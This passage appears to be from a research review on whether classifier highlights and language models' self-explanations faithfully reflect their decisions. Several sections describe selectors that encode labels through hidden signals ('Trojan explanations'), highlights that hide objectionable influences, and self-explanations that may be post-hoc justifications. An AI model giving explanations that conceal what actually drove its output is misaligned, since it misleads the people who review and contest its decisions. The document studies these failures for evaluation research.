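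*Learning to Explain* (2026) rejects the standard behind these criticisms. It points out that deletion tests use unnatural texts and miss redundant evidence, and it considers agreement with human rationales a more principled measure for high-stakes uses. Its system, ExpNet, learns to predict human rationales from a classifier's attention patterns. The objections to deletion tests are fair, but they don't show that agreement with people measures what a classifier relies on. A program trained to predict what people would mark can do so even when the classifier based its decision on something else, and in high-stakes uses people need to know when that happens.

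### What would show a change in reliance

A convincing test would delete the same words, such as the human spans, from the same texts for both classifiers. The comprehensiveness scores in the hate speech table come from deleting each classifier's own highlight, so a change in the score could come from the choice of words, from how the classifier responds to losing them, or both. If removing "enchanting" in the proposed test lowered the ordinary classifier's confidence from 0.90 to 0.80 and the span-trained one's from 0.90 to 0.60, the span-trained classifier would seem to rely on the word more. Both classifiers should first train on partly masked texts, so that neither is reacting to an unfamiliar kind of input.

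The test also has to cover words that people did not mark, since a classifier could give more weight to "enchanting" without giving less to "Spielberg". Researchers could plant a false clue in the training data, for example by making one director's name appear mostly in positive reviews. They would then swap that name for another in the test reviews and measure how much the predictions change. If training on spans works as hoped, the predictions of the span-trained classifier should change less than those of one trained without spans. Unlike deleting words, swapping names keeps the sentences natural.

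Both classifiers need to be trained many times, because attention and out-of-domain accuracy can vary considerably between runs. Any attribution scores should come from methods that were not used in training.

A third group of classifiers should be trained with the same penalty on randomly chosen words, as many per text as the human spans contain. Even random sentences helped in the film review experiments of 2010, and the steadier training that Ferreira and colleagues observed might not depend on which words people marked either. If random spans improved out-of-domain accuracy just as much, the improvement would not come from the annotators' reasons.

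## Classifiers that see only the selected span

In a select-then-predict classifier, such as the one Carton, Kanoria and Tan trained in 2021, a selector reads the whole text and picks a span, and a predictor receives only that span. This is stricter than a penalty on attention, which leaves every word available to the classifier. Nobody needs attribution scores or deletion tests to work out what the predictor read, because it received only the span. DeYoung and colleagues describe such highlights as faithful "by construction".

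### Learning to select without marked spans

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained a selector and a predictor together on beer reviews that give separate star ratings for appearance, smell and palate. One review gives a beer five stars for its look, and the matching highlight is "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". The training data contained no human spans. Both parts learned by reducing a single cost:

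cost = (predicted rating − actual rating)² + λ₁ × (words selected) + λ₂ × (switches)

A switch is a point where the text changes from selected to unselected or back. The six-word phrase about the color has two switches, one at each end, while six words scattered through the review could have twelve. The λ₁ term therefore favours short highlights and the λ₂ term favours connected ones.

Selecting a word is a yes-or-no choice, so training can't adjust it gradually as it would an attention weight. The selector instead gives each word a probability of being selected. The training program draws a few selections at random and makes those with lower loss more probable.

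Lei and colleagues checked the highlights against 994 reviews in which people had marked the aspect each sentence describes. About 96% of the words their model selected for appearance came from sentences about appearance, compared with 81% for an attention model. The figures for palate were 80% and 65%. The test is lenient because any word from the right sentence counts as correct, whether or not it gives a reason for the rating.

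### Training the parts separately

Joint training is unreliable. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) report that the scores of one version of the 2016 design on SST film sentences ranged from 0.47 to 0.84 depending on the random seed. One difficulty is that either part can dominate the other before both have learned anything useful. In *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, Ruggeri and Signorelli (2025) try to avoid this with a genetic search, which keeps and varies the best of many candidate models.

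Jain and colleagues avoid joint training altogether. Their method, FRESH, has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on full texts and score every word with an attribution method, such as attention or gradients.
2. Keep the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring continuous passage, up to a fixed length.
3. Train a new classifier on those extracts only.

The attribution scores in the first step don't have to be faithful to the first classifier, because the final label comes from the new classifier, which reads only the extract.

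The table gives macro F1 for the best version of each method.

| Dataset | Share of text kept | Full text | 2016 design | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST film sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Evidence Inference | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| MultiRC | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

FRESH loses very little performance on long film reviews, which repeat their verdict many times. It loses much more on SST, where 20% of a sentence is only three or four words. Jacovi and Goldberg collected results for these two methods and a third across nine datasets, and found that selecting a span first increased the number of errors by 0% to 199%.

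### Where human spans come in

Spans marked by people can be used to train the selector. The 2016 design can do this by adding a penalty for each word on which the selector and the annotator differ. In FRESH, the second step becomes a model trained on a mixture of human marks and attribution scores. Jain and colleagues tried both methods and found that the human spans helped the 2016 design considerably and FRESH slightly on Evidence Inference, but helped neither on MultiRC. Carton, Kanoria and Tan's results were similarly mixed.

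Supervision should also make the highlights more like what people would mark, but this is reassuring only if the selector can't influence the label in any other way.

### What the guarantee leaves out

*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) describes the 2016 design as ensuring that "the selected words were responsible for the classification". This is true of the predictor, but the selector processes the whole text, so the predictor's input depends on whatever led the selector to choose one span over another. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH can't readily show why it selected a particular rationale.

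Suppose there are 2,000 film reviews, half of them positive, and every review contains at least one full stop and one comma. The selector reads the full text and classifies 95% of the reviews correctly. It highlights a full stop in each review it classifies as positive and a comma in each it classifies as negative.

| | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain a full stop | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
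| Have a full stop highlighted | 950 | 50 | 95% |
| Have a comma highlighted | 50 | 950 | 5% |

The presence of a full stop in a review is not evidence of its label, but the selector's choice to highlight one can be. If the selector highlights full stops in reviews it classifies as positive, the predictor can be right 95% of the time just by learning that a full stop means "positive". The loss terms that encourage short and connected spans don't prevent this, since a single punctuation mark satisfies both.

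The highlight is faithful in the sense that the predictor received only the highlighted text. But the real decision happened in the selector, and it could have depended on anything in the review. If it depended on the name "Spielberg", replacing the name would change the highlight and therefore the label, even though the predictor never received the name.

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) explains how joint training can produce such a code without anyone designing it, even from data with no misleading correlations. Early in training, the selector might by chance highlight full stops slightly more often in positive reviews than in negative ones. The predictor then learns to treat a highlighted full stop as a weak positive sign. This rewards the selector for highlighting full stops in positive reviews, which strengthens the correlation, and the cycle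 repeats.

This problem differs from the older one, in which "Spielberg" actually appears more often in good reviews in the training data. In that case, highlighting the name would be informative. *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (2024) addresses the older problem by proposing a training objective that treats such correlations as noise.

### Evidence that selectors pass on the label

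Liu and colleagues show a real example that they admit they picked for effect. A reviewer describes a beer's appearance, and the system labels it positive but selects only a full stop as the rationale.

Jacovi and Goldberg looked for hidden signals more systematically. They trained a separate classifier to guess a system's decision from only the positions of the highlighted words. On IMDb film reviews, where chance is 50%, it guessed correctly 69% of the time for the 2016 design and 54% for FRESH. On news topics, where chance is 25%, it scored 41% and 35%. The highlight's length and its counts of punctuation marks and capital letters also predicted the decision somewhat better than the same measures of the full text.

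Jacovi and Goldberg point out that this doesn't prove the predictors used these signals. Positions could also be informative simply because reviewers tend to put praise and complaints in different places. The lower scores for FRESH are expected, because its selector isn't rewarded for helping the predictor.

Jain and colleagues showed people only the passages highlighted by FRESH and asked them for the label. On film reviews, people were 92% accurate with continuous highlights, close to the predictor's own score, so the predictor's accuracy can largely be explained without a hidden code. On MultiRC, they were only 69% accurate, compared with 65% for random passages and 87% for human rationales, so the FRESH highlights evidently left out much of what a reader needs.

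Liu and colleagues also trained a predictor on a random 10% of each beer review. It labelled about 95% of its training texts correctly, while a predictor trained on full reviews labelled about 58% of the same fragments correctly. They conclude that the fragments contained little sentiment and that the first predictor had learned meaningless patterns. The 58% is weak evidence for this, because the full-text predictor had never seen fragments and may have handled them badly. The first predictor's poor performance on new reviews is better evidence. It had apparently memorised chance patterns in the training texts, and in joint training such a predictor would give the selector bad feedback.

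### Checking the words left behind

If the highlight only signals the label, the real evidence must still be in the rest of the text. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) therefore adds a third model that tries to predict the label from the unselected words, and penalises the selector when this model does well.

The experiments used short descriptions of a beer's appearance, with highlights of about eight words. One selector predicts the label before it selects any words, which improves accuracy but makes a hidden signal very easy to learn. A classifier trained on the full descriptions was 87.1% accurate.

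| Selector | Accuracy from the highlight | Accuracy from the unselected words |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| 2016 design | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| 2016 design with third model | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Predicts the label first | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Predicts the label first, with third model | 85.3% | 73.6% |

The fourth row looks like a leak, because the highlight predicted the label almost as well as the full text did, yet removing it took away less evidence than removing random words. Adding the third model lowered accuracy on the unselected words to 73.6%. That is still far above the roughly 50% expected if no evidence remained, so the highlights were more complete but still left out some evidence.

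Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, argue that this remedy can't rule out a hidden signal. They imagine a selector that highlights the first word of a text for "positive" and the first two words for "negative", and that could also highlight all the real evidence to pass the third model's check. The predictor could ignore that evidence and use only the opening words, and the highlight would seem more reasonable than before. A selector could also choose a label first and then highlight the three words that best fit it, which would look like a genuine explanation.

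This argument shows that the problem is possible but not that it is common. Zheng and colleagues' own experiments tested a related question, whether people can understand how a selector chooses. They trained two select-then-predict systems on SST and replaced single words with near-synonyms, such as "piece" with "slice". Even when the predicted label stayed the same, the highlight changed after 34% of replacements in one system and 23% in the other. In the first system, over 70% of the changes were to words other than the one replaced. Graduate students who knew machine learning then tried to match highlights to the original and altered sentences, and got 45 of 80 right, which is close to chance. Highlights can be unstable without containing a code, but a selector this hard to predict would also be hard to check for one.

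### Training the predictor to ignore signals

Another approach is to prevent the predictor from using a code. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), which introduced the EVAL-X test, also proposes a method called REAL-X. Its predictor learns to estimate the label from any subset of the words, rather than from the selector's choices. Full stops would appear equally often in the positive and negative reviews it is trained on, so it would learn nothing from them. REAL-X would not stop a selector from predicting a label and then picking real words that go with it. Hsia and colleagues' ten-word highlights passed EVAL-X in this way.

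Liu and colleagues instead train a second selector, the attacker, to find parts of a review that make the predictor give the wrong label. For example, if the predictor associates full stops with positive reviews, the attacker can select a full stop in a negative review. The predictor then learns to give each label a probability of 50% when given the attacker's selection.

On the beer reviews, the attack succeeded very often without this extra training and around 50% of the time with it. A successful attack doesn't always expose a meaningless pattern, since a review with mixed opinions also contains real evidence for the other label. Liu and colleagues argue that the predictor will still learn from such evidence, because praise is more common in positive reviews than in negative ones.

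The highlights also became more like human ones. In nine tests on beer reviews, F1 for overlap with human spans rose by 0.9 to 9.0 points, with the largest gain from 48.8 to 57.8. These results come from a single random seed. Measuring overlap can detect a selector that highlights only a full stop, since it would score close to zero, but not one that chooses plausible words to fit a decision it has already made.

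A low overlap score doesn't necessarily indicate a leak either. According to *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025), once a selector has found part of the evidence, the rest adds so little to the prediction that training barely rewards finding it.

### What readers infer from a highlight

Jacovi and Goldberg call a highlight a "Trojan explanation" when it carries information in a way readers wouldn't expect, as the full stop does. They also describe a second failure, in which the highlighted words are sensible. Their example is a selector trained on human spans, which is given the review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." It classifies the review as negative because "Iran" is associated with negative reviews in its training data, but it highlights "disappointed" because annotators would never mark "Iran".

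The predictor receives only "disappointed" and outputs "negative". The word is generally an unreliable sign, since reviewers also write "not disappointed", but it becomes reliable if the selector highlights it only in reviews already judged negative. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" in the review would change the label, yet a reader shown only the highlight would think the system had merely put too much weight on "disappointed". The example is invented, but supervising selectors with human spans does risk rewarding them for hiding the influence of words that people would find objectionable.

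Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people read a highlight either as a summary, made before the decision and containing everything that informed it, or as evidence, chosen afterwards to support a decision based on the full text. A select-then-predict classifier guarantees neither. The highlight isn't a neutral summary if the selector has already determined the label, and it isn't evidence for a decision based on the full text, because the predictor's decision isn't based on the full text. Jacovi and Goldberg base this on research into how people explain behaviour to each other, and did not test what readers of highlights believe.

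The difference matters to someone disputing a decision. In another of their examples, a long, mixed review of a book holder is labeled "positive", and the highlight is the single word "nice". A customer can't tell whether the product's sturdiness affected the label, because the selector's input included the comments about sturdiness but the predictor's did not.

In an alternative called predict-select-verify, a classifier labels the full text before a selector picks a span. The same classifier then has to give the same label from the span alone. Because the label comes from the full text, the selector can't influence it and no accuracy is lost. The classifier is also trained on randomly highlighted texts, so that its training data includes fragments as well as full texts.

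This check supports a weaker claim. In the earlier example of the thriller, a classifier that relied on the actor's name might also label "gripping" and "beautifully shot" positive when given only those words. They would pass the check, though they had little to do with the original decision. Like a good sufficiency score, a successful check does not show what the classifier used when it had the whole text. Zheng and colleagues prefer to keep selection before prediction and to require a selector that people can understand.

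### The same design in newer models

Researchers now apply the idea to models that write their reasons. *Relational Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about images. It first writes subject-predicate-object statements about how things in the image are related. It then discards the image and answers from the question and the statements, giving more weight to the statements it rated as more important. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) uses an attention mask to stop a language model's final claim from bypassing its written rationale.

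Both designs block the direct route from the input to the answer, as the 2016 predictor did, but the part that generates the rationale still receives the whole input. It could compute an answer first and then generate statements that lead to it. *Decodable but Not Faithful* therefore treats the mask as optional and adds separate tests of whether the correct answer can be read from the model's internal representation of the rationale, whether the claim changes accordingly when someone changes the rationale, and whether the rationale causally influences the claim. A similar test for highlights would change words outside the selected span, as in the swap of "Iran" for "Hawaii", and check whether the label changes.

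## Language models that highlight their own reasons

A large language model can classify a text and pick out reasons for the label without training on labelled examples. For instance, a user can paste in a film review and ask whether it is positive or negative and which words decided the answer. The model then does the work of both the annotator and the classifier. Researchers call the reason it gives a self-explanation, whether it is a list of words or a written reason.

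In a select-then-predict classifier, the predictor sees only the highlighted words, but a language model reads the whole review. It then generates its list of words as more text, and nothing in its design ties that list to whatever produced the label. The model may list "horrendous" because the word led to the label, or because people who explain negative labels tend to quote such words. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) point out in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* that a model that imitates people closely enough, both when it labels and when it explains, could list the right words without access to its own workings.

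Self-explanations are attractive partly because they need few calls to the model. Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, estimate that LIME or SHAP needs 100 to 1,000 calls for each text, while a direct request can take just one.

Requiring an excerpt made crowd workers' labels much more accurate, but figures from Tan and colleagues show no such benefit for two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. On 100 reviews from each of three sources, the models were 96% to 99% accurate when they gave the label and excerpt together, and 94% to 99% accurate when they gave the label first. The reviews were so easy to label that accuracy had little room to improve.

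### Masking the words and asking again

Madsen and colleagues test self-explanations with what they call a self-consistency check. For a film review, it has four steps:

1. The model labels the review as positive, negative, neutral or unknown.
2. The model lists the most important words, "such that without these words the sentiment can not be determined".
3. A program replaces those words in the review with a marker that reads "redacted".
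4. In a new session, the model labels the redacted review under the same instructions as before.

The list passes if the model can no longer classify the review. Other researchers count any change of label, and use the term "flip rate" for the share of texts whose label changes. The new session matters because earlier text in the conversation can influence the model. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025), which tested rewritten texts, found that keeping the first label and the instructions in the conversation significantly affected the second label.

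Suppose a model labels the review "The plot is dull and I want my money back" negative and lists "dull" as its reason. If the label changes to "unknown" when researchers redact "dull", the word affected the model's answer. But redacting a list that covered most of the review would usually change the label too, so researchers need to compare how often the label changes with how often it changes when they redact an equal number of random words.

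An unchanged label is harder to interpret. The remaining evidence, here "I want my money back", may be enough for the label, as in other deletion tests. The model's confidence, which the check doesn't measure, may have fallen from 0.95 to 0.55. Or the model may favour one label whatever the text. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024), hiding an entire review changed the sentiment label only half the time. Madsen and colleagues add that a differently worded request might have produced a better list, so a failed check is less informative than a passed one.

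Their own results, from models that are now old, varied widely. The word lists of Llama 2 70B were faithful on two of four tasks, but not on film reviews. Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, did far better on film reviews than any other model they tested. Rewording the prompts changed Llama 2 70B's results little, so its failures were probably not due to the wording of one prompt.

### Listed words compared with attribution scores

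In another early study, *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) compared the words a model lists with those picked out by three attribution methods, one based on attention and two on gradients. They asked for as many words as people had marked in each text. The table shows flip rates on 300 sentence pairs from e-SNLI, after they trained the models on the task.

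| Masked words | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed by the model | 16% | 33% | 22% |
| Chosen by the best attribution method | 50% | 47% | 46% |
| Marked by people | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| Random | 27% | 27% | 28% |
| All | 69% | 57% | 81% |

For two of the models, masking the listed words changed the label less often than masking random ones. One likely reason is that the models sometimes listed too few words, or words that were not in the text, which left less to mask. On the other two tasks, checking claims and identifying medical occupations from biographies, the listed words did better than random ones but worse than those chosen by the best attribution method.

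In seven of the nine combinations of model and task, masking the spans that people highlighted changed the model's label more often than masking any machine highlight, including the spans the model itself listed.

Most people use language models without first training them on a task, and there is less evidence for that case. Before training, the models were close to guessing on e-SNLI. Masking every word changed none of the labels from Mistral or Llama 2, so the test could not be used to tell good highlights from bad ones. All three models were accurate before training only on the biographies. On that dataset, the best attribution method did better than the listed words for Mistral (30% to 19%) and Llama 2 (37% to 21%), but Llama 3's listed words did better than any attribution method (37% to 29%).

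As training made Llama 3 more accurate on e-SNLI, the words it listed as reasons matched human spans less closely, with the F1 score falling from 43 to 30. Over the same training, the score for words selected by one gradient method rose from 45 to 49. This suggests that the listed words are not simply the ones the classifier uses. But training on labels alone may also have made the model worse at following other instructions, such as a request for a list.

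Brandl and Eberle, in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about attribution methods. They tested Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, without further training, on three tasks:

- judging the sentiment of film-review sentences in English, Danish and Italian
- finding signs of forced labour in English news articles, using indicators from the International Labour Organization
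- checking claims about climate change against snippets from Wikipedia

They first measured how well the listed words matched human spans, using Cohen's kappa and only texts that the model had labelled correctly.

| Texts | Kappa with human spans |
|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | Mostly 0.4–0.6, but 0.31–0.33 for Mistral in Danish and Italian and Gemma in Danish |
| News: excessive overtime | 0.21–0.48 |
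| News: physical and sexual violence | 0.27–0.41 |
| News: abusive working and living conditions | 0.19–0.27 |
| News: abuse of vulnerability | 0.12–0.17 |
| Climate claims | 0.12–0.24 |

The match was closest where the evidence consisted of obvious keywords, such as "hours" for overtime. Abuse of vulnerability has no such keywords. The news articles were also about 45 times as long as the film sentences. The low scores on climate claims partly reflect the difficulty of the task, since agreement among the three people who marked the evidence averaged only 0.36.

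To test faithfulness on the film sentences and news articles, Brandl and Eberle masked more and more words and tracked the gap between the model's probabilities for the right and wrong answers. The gap shrank fastest when they masked the words the models had listed, especially as they masked the first 5% to 10% of the text. It shrank almost as fast with the spans people had marked, and generally more slowly with the words chosen by the two attribution methods. They also found that attribution methods often give their highest scores to formatting, such as the marker that opens the input, rather than to evidence in the article.

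However, the test favoured the words chosen by humans and those listed by the model. These words were unranked, so Brandl and Eberle searched for the ones whose removal affected the model most and masked those first. For the attribution methods, they used each method's own ranking. If a model lists ten words and only one matters, the search finds that word and masking it produces a steep drop, even though the model had not ranked it first. The drop was less pronounced when they masked the listed words in random order. The result therefore shows that the lists contain influential words, but not that self-explanations identify them better than attribution methods do.

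The two studies also differ in their models, tasks and attribution methods, and in whether the models had extra training. Neither shows that one kind of highlight is more faithful in general.

### Other results from 2025 and 2026

Another recent study helps in interpreting low flip rates. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) asked two versions of Tulu 2, a model based on Llama 2, for the most important word in a text. Masking that word changed the label for 12% to 25% of texts, depending on the model and task.

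They then masked each word in turn to find the one that most reduced the model's confidence. On 1,000 tweets, masking that word changed the label 34% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one, compared with 12% and 13% for the words the models had named. Even a nearly perfect choice of word would therefore have left the label unchanged on about two thirds of the tweets, but the models' choices still did much worse than that.

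Doi and colleagues trained the models on words found this way to improve their answers. On new tweets, the flip rate rose to 30% for the smaller model and 26% for the larger. It also rose in three of the four other combinations of model and task. Models trained to name influential words also became better at rewriting a text to change its label, so they had not just learned one answer format. But the training words and the test both relied on masking, so the models may have learned which words matter when masked rather than which they rely on in ordinary text.

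Tan and colleagues report much higher rates for GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, using a different test. The model lists the words most important to its label, the researchers mask them, and the model fills the gaps to reverse the sentiment. With three words masked, GPT-4o's label changed for 93% of short product reviews and 44% of film reviews averaging 213 words. Without a comparison with random words, these rates mostly show how easy it is to rewrite a review through a few gaps, not whether the original words mattered. In "I liked the film", for example, a model could reverse the label by replacing "the" with "nothing about the", even though "the" has no bearing on the sentiment.

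*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own label for it changed. They could edit any part of the text, but had to change as little as possible. The study tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on film reviews and e-SNLI. Larger models were much better at changing their own labels, with a gain of about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. More of the larger models' edits also fell within the spans that people had highlighted.

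Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at locating the evidence behind their predictions. That may be true, but larger models also write better, and a model can write a text with the opposite label without identifying what produced its original prediction.

When they prompted a model to name the key evidence before editing, its edits matched human spans better but changed the label less often. The prompt made the explanations more plausible but less faithful, so a better match with human spans isn't evidence of faithfulness here.

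An edit that changes a model's answer may also show little about what the model requires to change it. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) used tables of a few facts instead of free text, which let them calculate the smallest change that would alter each answer. They asked OpenAI's o3 how a house would have to differ for the model to predict a price above $1.5 million. In 46% of cases, o3 described the largest house the data allowed, which changes the prediction but doesn't show where the threshold is. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the edits were usually too small to alter the answer. Among the seven models tested, the more capable ones were not clearly better.

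Evidence from written explanations is more encouraging. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, for every model tested, a second model predicted its answers better after seeing its explanations. With the best explanations, the second model corrected about a third of its wrong predictions. Larger Qwen 3 models gave more helpful explanations, but proprietary models showed no clear trend, so the gains from size that Kalyvas and colleagues found may not continue indefinitely.

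*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit self-explanations. It warns that asking a model for an explanation may affect the label it chooses. Getting the label before mentioning an explanation reduces this problem, but the words the model then lists could still be a justification made up afterwards.

### Language models in place of human annotators

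Language models can also mark spans in texts that they did not write or classify. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, compared six models with people at marking errors in computer-written summaries of data, errors in translations, and propaganda techniques in news. This work is similar to marking reasons for a label, although the spans mark faults or techniques instead.

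On the data summaries, the best models agreed with crowd workers about as well as two crowd workers agreed with each other. On propaganda, the best model scored 0.16 on a measure of agreement, compared with 0.31 for trained annotators. Annotating 1,000 summaries cost about $500 with crowd workers and $3.60 with o3-mini, which took 22 seconds per summary compared with the crowd workers' 129.

The researchers also checked samples by hand and judged 49.5% of the models' annotations and about 45% of the crowd workers' to be correct. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the models' sample included propaganda and the crowd workers' did not. The models' correct annotations overlapped only 24% with human ones, or 51% if the type of error didn't have to match. A model can therefore mark a real error and still score badly against human spans.

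Requiring a reason for each span had almost no effect on the models' scores. On 84 summaries, Llama 3.3's F1 score against the researchers' own annotations was 0.20 with reasons and 0.22 without, and DeepSeek-R1's was 0.25 with reasons and 0.24 without. Asking Llama 3.3 to reason step by step before marking spans lowered its score to 0.09, because it produced arguments against marking real errors and marked far fewer spans.

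Newer models still agree with people less than people agree with each other about where the errors in a translation are. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) tested four models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.5, which had to score translations and mark the errors in them. On a 2025 test set covering 14 language pairs, the F1 score for overlapping spans was 0.30 or 0.31 between models and people, and 0.45 between people. At least 80% of the positions the models gave for their spans did not match the words they quoted. The researchers had to search for the quoted words and use the first match, which may be the wrong one if the words occur more than once.

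About 60% of the translations into Egyptian Arabic were actually in Modern Standard Arabic. The instructions were to score these zero, and the human annotators consistently did so, but the models gave them high scores because the translations were otherwise accurate. If a researcher used these models' annotations instead of human ones as the standard for judging highlights, another model that made the same mistake would wrongly appear to agree with human judgement.

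Neither study tried this substitution, so the size of the loss is unknown. But in principle, an overlap score against model spans no longer measures plausibility, because it compares one machine's choices with another's. If the same model supplies both the standard and the highlights, a good score may show only that the model is consistent. The standard would also no longer reflect differences between people, such as those Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues found between ethnic and age groups. Kasner and colleagues report that the models already used a narrower range of error categories than people did.

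Kasner and colleagues recommend checking a model's annotations against a sample marked by experts, and suggest letting people correct the model's spans instead of starting from scratch. Almaghout and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which people with such help marked 1.6 errors per passage and people working alone marked 0.5. Some of the extra marks may be errors that people would otherwise have missed, and others may be model suggestions that people accepted without question.
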